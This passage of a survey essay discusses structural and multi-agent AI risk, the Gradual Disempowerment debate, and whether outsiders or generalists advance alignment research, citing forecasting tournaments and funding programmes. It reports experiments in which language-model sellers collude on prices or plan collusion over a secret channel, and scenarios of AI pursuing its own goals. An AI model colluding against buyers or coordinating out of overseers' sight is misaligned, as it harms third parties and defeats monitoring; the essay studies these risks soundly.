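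Andrew Critch reached a similar idea from mathematics. He had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and then at MIRI. In 2020 he and the machine learning researcher David Krueger published a research agenda that sorted problems by how many people and how many AI systems they involve. Most alignment research concerned one person and one system. Critch expected companies to do much of that work anyway, since customers want products that obey them. He thought cases with many people and many systems needed more attention.

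In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. In one of them, companies automate their own management because those that do so outcompete the rest. They trade increasingly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it and eventually uses up resources that people need to live. If one company held back, a competitor would take its place. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process".

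A critic asked where, in this scenario, an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. This is a good question, because shareholders also need clean air and water. The scenario can happen only if some companies disobey their owners, or if each company does a little damage that falls mostly on other people. Economists have long studied the second case as an externality, and governments sometimes manage to regulate it.

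Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with interdisciplinary feedback on the concept, explained that roles in a market matter more here than particular companies' choices. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators. These are ordinary questions for a social scientist. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, treats Critch's concept as essentially the same as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

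Dafoe also worked with computer scientists, mostly at DeepMind, on a 2020 agenda for cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can help people and one another cooperate. They pointed out that much research on multiple agents had used games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, unlike most situations in traffic, trade and diplomacy.

### Experiments with several agents

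*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what can go wrong between AI systems. It describes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents want compatible things but fail to act together; conflict, where their aims clash; and collusion, where they cooperate at somebody else's expense. Seven conditions make these failures more likely: agents know different things, networks spread errors, competition selects for harmful traits, feedback makes a system unstable, agents cannot make credible promises, a group develops aims or abilities that no member has, and many connected agents give attackers more openings.

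In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, then had the two make way for an ambulance. The pair failed to coordinate in 77.5% of trials, compared with 5% for models without this training. Each model followed the rules it was trained on, so testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

Collusion is harder to prevent because the agents gain from it. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the market sets the price like this:

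price = 120 − (first seller's output) − (second seller's output)

If each seller chooses its output independently to maximise its own profit, both make 40 units, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600. If both make only 30 units, the price rises to $60 and each earns $1,800. But a seller that made 45 units while the other stayed at 30 would earn $2,025, so collusion lasts only if the sellers have some way to enforce it. Under collusion, buyers pay 50% more per unit, even though each seller may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

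*Institutional AI* (2026) reports on language models that ran competing sellers in markets of this kind. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference, but a monitoring system that imposed penalties cut the figure to 5.6%. This supports Critch's view that aligning individual agents is not enough, although competition authorities have also used monitoring and fines on human sellers for decades. Auditors who read only what agents write can overestimate the problem. In *Colosseum* (2026), agents with a secret channel often planned to collude and then chose actions that did little harm.

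Governments have started to take an interest. An Australian government department funded *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on the subject.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Krueger returned to the problem as one of the writers of a paper on a much slower and larger failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society for good without any AI system trying to take it. Jan Kulveit trained as a physicist, while Krueger and David Duvenaud are professors of machine learning. Their argument has roughly these steps:

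1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI can increasingly do that work and thinking, and competition rewards those who use it, so the systems will need people less.
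4. A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

In the economy, people lose their wages and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI comes to produce most of what people read and watch. A culture that led its members to starve used to die out with them, but one that machines produce and spread could survive. In politics, a state that can tax machines and police its streets with them has less reason to listen to citizens. Christiano's 2019 scenario, in which society pursues the wrong measures of success, is similar, but he put less weight on institutions' need for human labour.

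### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The second step is a claim about history, which the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho made independently at almost the same time. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared on 28 January 2025, and the first version of his essay, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), is dated the next day. Carvalho draws on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power to prevent unrest. Strikes and riots threatened both production and the elites' safety. Carvalho argues that if AI and robots replace workers, elites will have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income.

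How widely experts accept this history is unclear. *An overview of arguments for concern about automation* reports that an hour or two of searching turned up no history books that supported it, though many economists and political scientists seemed to accept it tacitly. Oil states offer a rough test, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens' work. Many are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive at least a partial loss of the government's need for people's taxes.

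The third step depends on how much work AI eventually takes over. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham points out that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is based on one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, there is a limit to how complex useful tasks can be, so machines eventually do all of them and the share of income going to wages collapses. In another, there are always harder tasks, and workers keep their share, at least at first. In the United States, labour's share of business output fell from 65.8% in 1947 to 54.1% in early 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. This is the lowest figure on record, but the share has been declining for a long time, so AI cannot be the only cause.

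### Owners, voters and assistants

Tom Davidson, who with Alexis Carlier had examined Hanson's argument about agency rents, raised the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own capital. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers earn $60 and owners $40. If AI raises output to $1,000 and nobody needs workers, owners get the full $1,000. People's total income is ten times higher, but anyone who lived on wages alone now has none. If AI systems earned wages too, Davidson expects that competition between them would push their pay down to the cost of their computing, and that governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore predicts extreme inequality among people, with some of them still in charge.

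Kulveit answered that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A co-author added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Kulveit also gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed, and James II was overthrown. The example shows that a formal title can outlast real control, but it is poor evidence that control is lost without a fight.

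Voters are another possible check. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that voters who feel shut out of a booming economy may stop the boom. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism from the social sciences. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, serious conflict could begin well before AI can replace people, because people react to what they expect, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

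This is a strong objection to the idea that the slide would be smooth, but it is less clear that the opposition would win. Strikes and revolts have often worked because rulers needed workers and soldiers, and AI might reduce that need. In one economic model, a state that represents the owners of capital can respond to the threat of revolt by limiting automation, sharing wealth or repressing protest. It prefers repression unless the threat is weak or there is very little capital, and more capital brings more automation and more repression. Resistance therefore has a better chance early, while people still have economic leverage.

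Votes also depend on what people want, and AI may influence that. Davidson thought that people with money would keep control of culture because they decide what to buy. Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a related problem, in which leaders need a majority but do not know which policies they will want later. They can change the result more easily if the public is evenly divided. Reversing a 52–48 majority requires 3% of voters to switch sides, while reversing an 80–20 majority requires 31%. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, leaders in the model divide the public faster. With two rival groups of leaders, the effect is less certain, and each group may try to unite the public behind itself to shut the other out.

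Davidson relies heavily on truthful AI assistants, which could warn people that they were losing control and help them coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But companies and governments will have assistants too, and probably better ones. Someone who sues a large company today can hope to outwit its employees, but a cheap assistant may have little chance against one with far more computing power. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how wealthy people could use better agents to get better results from courts and hospitals, but also how public agents could help everyone claim the benefits they are entitled to. A co-author also asked why political leaders already ignore good advice so often.

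Finally, Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But gradual progress in AI can have sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which, under certain conditions, human employment changes smoothly if companies combine people and machines. If each company already uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can make the machine-only companies cheaper and drive all the others out of business at once.

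### From a small elite to nobody

Even if most people lost their influence, a few might keep theirs. Davidson could not see how the heads of leading governments and AI companies would lose control of systems that obeyed them, since these leaders are few and would have strong reasons to cooperate. He guessed that, if technical alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

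Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of a state or large company often serve it more than they control it. If government AI systems are loyal to the government as an institution, officials may come to approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to a president, the result is closer to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee losing control to the systems and change the systems' goals. A co-author suggested that some leaders would accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI pursues its own goals. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

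The same co-author said he was mainly concerned about a severe trade-off between safety and performance. Researchers might know how to align AI, but competition would prevent companies from using the safer version. This is plausible, but it concedes part of the argument, because people would then lose control to misaligned systems. Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit counts a system as aligned if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well. Under a stricter definition, which requires a system to serve humanity as a whole, he agrees that the danger depends on misalignment.

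### A political problem or an alignment problem?

Some writers had described much of the danger without mentioning alignment. An older essay in The National Interest, *When the Robots Rise*, warned that democracy might not survive if automation destroyed the middle class, and that elites would resist redistribution more fiercely the more they had to lose. Four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) said that whoever controls very capable AI could undermine democratic institutions. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's distinction between institutions that let most people take part in the economy and those that enrich a few.

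Economists have since modelled parts of the argument more than the whole. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, project GDP, wages, unemployment and labour's share of income to 2030. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares how different policies would affect inequality among people as AI takes over some or all essential tasks. These questions are useful, but a wage forecast does not show whether a government will still want to redistribute income once it no longer needs workers. The models of repression and persuasion address that more directly, though both still have human rulers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to the alignment researchers' worry. It compares the cost of automating work with the cost of checking it, and includes "alignment drift" and a "resource leak", which it analyses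 partly with predator-prey equations.

So the gap was narrower than the usual models suggest. Political economists do not assume that institutions serve everyone, and they had the main tools for the first half of the argument. Alignment researchers have less excuse, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk in 2019 without special access to any AI system. The less familiar claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that the winners might lose control too. Carvalho deliberately leaves that out, saying that his essay is not about loss of control over AI and that the pressing problem is "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI".

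The difference affects what governments should do. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, antitrust enforcement and taxes that do not favour machines over workers, and Carvalho also considers competition policy critical. These measures make sense if the danger is that a few people will own everything. They would help less if the owners were losing control too. That danger would also require measuring how much influence people still have and working out how to align whole institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. The evidence for the political danger is much better, because elites have often neglected people they did not need, while no society has yet handed its government to machines.

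## Whether generalists caught what specialists missed

The people who first described a gradual loss of human influence included two political scientists, a mathematician who had traded stocks, a physicist and an economist. Their backgrounds could be used to argue for three separate claims: that generalists notice more problems, that they judge known risks more accurately, or that newcomers from other fields bring new approaches. A person can be good at one of these and bad at the others. Raising a problem first doesn't show that someone judges risks well, which we can test only with forecasts whose outcomes are known. Testing whether newcomers help also requires counting the ones who achieved nothing.

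### Who raised the problems first

Eight early statements of the three problems between fields came from people with these backgrounds:

| Problem | Early statement | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that models learn | Dai, 2003 | Cryptography |
| | Yudkowsky, about 2016 | Self-taught, theory of ideal agents |
| | Christiano, 2016 | Learning theory, with work on reinforcement learning and AIXI |
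| Biases of the people who rate models | Irving and Askell, 2019 | Computer science and philosophy |
| Gradual loss of influence | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Political science |
| | Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Mathematics, stock trading and MIRI; machine learning |
| | Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025 | Physics and machine learning, among others |
| | Carvalho, 2025 | Economics |

Christiano counts as a generalist, and so does Critch if stock trading counts as economics. Three of the eight statements came from teams whose members had different training. Two more came from specialists, the political scientists and Carvalho, whose fields already had suitable ideas. In this small sample, mixed teams and specialists from neglected fields did at least as well as generalists. Armstrong's two papers on the off switch show that a researcher who knows two fields won't necessarily use both at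 once.

Even this modest result for generalists is biased in their favour. A specialist who kept to a field's standard model could not have been the first to state a problem that lay between fields. Alignment also had no established training, so nearly everyone who worked on it early came from another field. If generalists are as common as authors who crossed between AI safety and AI ethics in Roytburg and Miller's network, they should be the first to state a problem about half the time by chance.

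A more serious bias comes from counting only the ideas that proved important. Suppose generalists publish 500 warnings and specialists publish 100, and five from each group turn out to matter. The two groups have the same number of successes, but only 1% of the generalists' warnings were worth heeding, compared with 5% of the specialists'. Nobody knows which group the real numbers would favour, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. Scoring the warnings would also be hard. Christiano's argument about agents in simulated universes looks prescient because it resembles the later work on learned goals, but it would look like a curiosity if that work had come to nothing.

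A fairer test would be to collect every warning published in some past year, such as 2016, and compare the training of the people whose warnings mattered with that of everyone else who published one. Most of the warnings would be in old forum posts and papers. Someone would still have to decide which ones had mattered, preferably without seeing who wrote them.

### A tournament on existential risk

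Forecasts are easier to score than warnings. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. From June to October they answered up to 172 questions, argued about them in teams and could earn money by persuading one another.

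Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the superforecasters "generalists", but the superforecasters are a different kind of generalist, since they need not have trained in any subject they forecast.

The superforecasters were much less worried than the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, which the superforecasters thought had a 0.38% chance of causing extinction.

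Months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence for what they already thought, because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about 2100. In line with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

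In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. This is probably a better use of their time than arguing more about 2100.

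Training may not be the main reason for the gap. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that only experts unusually open to strange ideas would spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The experts who stayed may therefore differ from other experts as much as they differ from the superforecasters.

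Estimates of very small risks also depend on how people are asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An Institute staff member thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter here.

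### Who was more accurate?

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, but 38 of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

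Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

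On average, the experts gave these outcomes 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. This seems to favor the specialists, but the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

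In both subjects, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The simplest explanation is that people expect fast progress in their own field, a bias that helps when the field is moving quickly. A later survey fits this pattern. Superforecasters are the specialists when the subject is forecasting, and they expect AI to beat them at it by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The median expert in that survey said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

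Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no relation to how dangerous people thought the future was, so we can't use the tournament to decide whom to believe about AI and extinction. The sample is also small, especially since several of the questions depend on the same trend. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

### Why forecasting is not noticing

The tournament gave participants the questions, so it did not test whether they could notice a problem, which requires thinking of a question that nobody has asked. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold considered the possibility but misjudged it. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, described in 2019 how a network could learn the wrong goal, but they had no way to estimate how often it would happen.

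Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change can therefore score well, even though it would fail to predict any change that did occur.

Noticing problems and forecasting them call for different habits. Someone who lists a hundred ways an AI system might fail, and gives each a 1% chance, has judged the odds well if one comes true. A tally of who described each problem first would include that one as a discovery and leave out the other 99. A forecaster who had never thought of any of them would lose no points, because a forecasting score covers only the questions asked.

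Forecasters could still be useful once somebody else has noticed a problem. The tournament's clearest success was the median of all the forecasts, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although even the median did not beat the rule that extended trends. A group like this could help decide which of a hundred listed failures deserves money first.

### Outsiders who solve other people's problems

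Research on science in general offers more evidence about newcomers, much of it encouraging. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied contests on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to research problems. The companies had failed to solve these 166 problems themselves. Outsiders solved 49 of them, or about 30%.

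Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, including 39 from winners. They asked how far the problem lay from each person's own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside the field) to 7 (outside it). They report that each additional point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, but their statistical model works in probabilities, so they may mean 3.3 percentage points, which would be a much bigger effect. Either way, the effect was barely statistically significant, and it weakened when they excluded people who had worked in teams.

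They also treated women as outsiders to the scientific establishment. Seven of the 32 women in the survey had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men.

After allowing for the other factors, people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, so the results do not show an advantage for generalists. The typical successful outsider was a specialist in another field. Most winners (72.5%) said that they had built on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a company had taken for a chemistry problem. The physicist had to know electromagnetism well, but the company already knew it had a problem.

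Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for the same kind of mixing in 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's references, they checked whether other papers cited the two together more or less often than expected by chance. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in most papers, and as novel if its most unusual pairs were rarer than chance would predict. They defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

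| Paper's references | Share that became hits |
|---|---|
| Conventional, with some novel pairs | 9.11% |
| Conventional, without novel pairs | 5.82% |
| Less conventional, with some novel pairs | 5.33% |
| Less conventional, without novel pairs | 2.05% |

Novel papers without a conventional base did barely better than the average of 5%. The most successful papers stayed mostly within familiar work and added something from elsewhere. Teams of three or more were also more likely than single authors to include novel pairs (49.7% of papers against 36.1%), without being less conventional overall. So a paper can get its unusual element from a colleague, without anyone on the team being a generalist.

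Shi and Evans (2019) make the most direct comparison of generalists, mixed teams and outsiders in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*. They analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million patents. For each paper, they measured how unusual the mix of journals was in one researcher's career and across the team, and how far the team's background was from the audience of the journal that published it.

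In biomedicine, all three measures were associated with greater success, distance from the audience most strongly. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but distance made no significant difference for patents. Shi and Evans conclude that breakthroughs come less from interdisciplinary careers or teams than from researchers in one field who solve a problem in a distant one. They published a later version in 2023 as *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*.

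Citations are only a rough measure of importance, and prize committees don't always reward the same work that researchers cite. Nobel-winning papers in medicine had very unusual contents but cited a more ordinary mix of journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans think that field-based prize committees undervalue work that crosses boundaries. Perhaps they do, but such work can also collect more citations because readers in both fields can cite it.

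### The cost of changing fields

Studies that follow people rather than papers are less encouraging. Established researchers who move to a new subject publish less successfully and are cited less, an effect known as the pivot penalty. The usual explanation is that they leave behind their expertise, reputation and contacts.

Students have less to leave behind, so they might lose little by changing subject early. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the size of each change by how differently researchers in the two subjects write. They compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, and allowed for grades,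 test scores and other differences.

An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Admitted students who had changed subject also finished more slowly, with a rate of graduating at any given time 10.7% lower than that of students who had stayed in their subject. They published about as much and were cited about as often, and they were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year.

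Students who had changed subject did no better than their classmates, as they should have if prejudiced admissions committees had accepted only the exceptional ones. The committees' caution therefore looks reasonable, at least by the measures that universities record. Xiang and colleagues point out that a field may still gain from newcomers who are themselves worse off for switching. They also found signs that a reference from someone in the new field removes about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, although this result was not statistically significant with their main measure of distance.

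Both sets of findings can be true, because Shi and Evans could count only published papers. To use invented numbers, if 100 researchers each write a paper for their own field, 60 get published and 10% of those become hits, that makes six hits. If another 100 write for a distant field, where only ten get published and 35% of those become hits, that makes three or four. The outsiders' published papers are 3.5 times as likely to be hits, but an outsider who writes a paper is less likely to produce one. If enough outsiders fail to publish, their advantage disappears.

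The studies also measure different ways of working outside one's field. InnoCentive's winners kept their jobs and their expertise and spent an average of 112 hours on someone else's problem, while a doctoral student who changes subject has to learn the new field from the beginning. If this carries over to alignment, it may be better to give an economist a well-stated problem than to retrain the economist as an alignment researcher. Someone would still have to state the problem, which outsiders in these studies rarely did.

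### Refine and PIBBSS

A few programmes have tried to bring outsiders into alignment. Refine, an incubator run by the London company Conjecture, was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, instead of more people to work on existing ones. It took five participants in 2022.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the programme's founder writes that none of its five participants met its aim. By his account, two were pursuing their own ideas, but not radically different ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth needed to learn more first. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

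The founder blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community interested in reasoning and AI risk, so the applicants were much alike. He wrote that there was "no way" he would end up with a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate their own ideas and handle the strain of independent research. In his view, the programme should have started with the state of the field and exercises in finding holes in it.

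These are sensible criticisms, but five people are too few to show that such a programme can't work. Even if each participant had a one in five chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. He also judged them a few weeks after they finished, and a new research agenda may take years to develop.

His other doubt is harder to answer. He came to think that by recruiting people to find new directions, he was leaving the difficult question of what would solve alignment to somebody else. He preferred to work on it himself and ended the programme. This is a fair choice for one researcher with a plan but poor advice for a field, because the researcher's plan may depend on assumptions that only an outsider would question.

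Refine's founder says that PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, recruited a more diverse group than Refine did, but that it too struggled to recruit from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. Those fields supplied some of the earliest warnings about people's biases and institutions, so past experience suggests the programmes should have looked in the fields where they found it hardest to recruit.

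### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has tried something closer to InnoCentive's method on a much larger scale. Its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025, publishes problems and pays researchers from any field to work on them. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites people "who may have never considered this topic before". Grants in the first round ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the Institute offers computing power and discussions with an alignment researcher.

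In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, who had called for social scientists in 2019, estimates that people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. He argues that a new approach therefore has a better chance of success than it would in an older field. He points to public-key cryptography, which grew from the idea that some calculations are easy to do and hard to undo. The example shows that one idea can transform a subject, but not how often that happens, because people rarely write about the subjects where no such idea arrived.

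Irving argues, more practically, that researchers respond to well-stated problems and that alignment has few. He wants its problems written in the language of each discipline, with an explicit statement of what each version captures and what it misses. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* follows the first part of this advice. It divides the work into questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own area.

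Listing problems by discipline makes it easy for an economist to start work, but problems that fall between fields have no obvious place on the list and are harder to notice. An economist who skips the other sections also won't see what economics leaves out. The Institute says it welcomes projects on problems it hasn't listed, and Irving wants it to act as "glue", so that people working on one part know how it connects to others. For example, methods that judge an AI by its answers may miss failures that other researchers can find inside the network, and those researchers need someone to say which answers are good.

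UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, by which time the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the winning projects came from eight countries.

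Some of the winners are the kind of specialist that the research on outsiders favours. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on how rules and information shape people's behaviour. With their colleagues, they are studying, among other things, what changes when a designer can decide what an agent remembers. Economists don't need to consider this when they model employees, because an employer can't make a worker forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers better predict which of many possible models they will get.

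Other winners were already well established in AI. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system designed to assess hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio is also one of the project's expert advisers. A mix of newcomers and insiders is reasonable, but it means the number of projects doesn't show how many outsiders were funded.

The Institute said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer. A later version of its website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says the Institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The first awards are less than a year old, so it is too soon to judge research of this kind. Once the projects have produced results, the Institute could compare the newcomers it funded with the established alignment researchers,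 and both with the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down. It should record failures as carefully as successes, and note which projects raised a problem that was not on its list.
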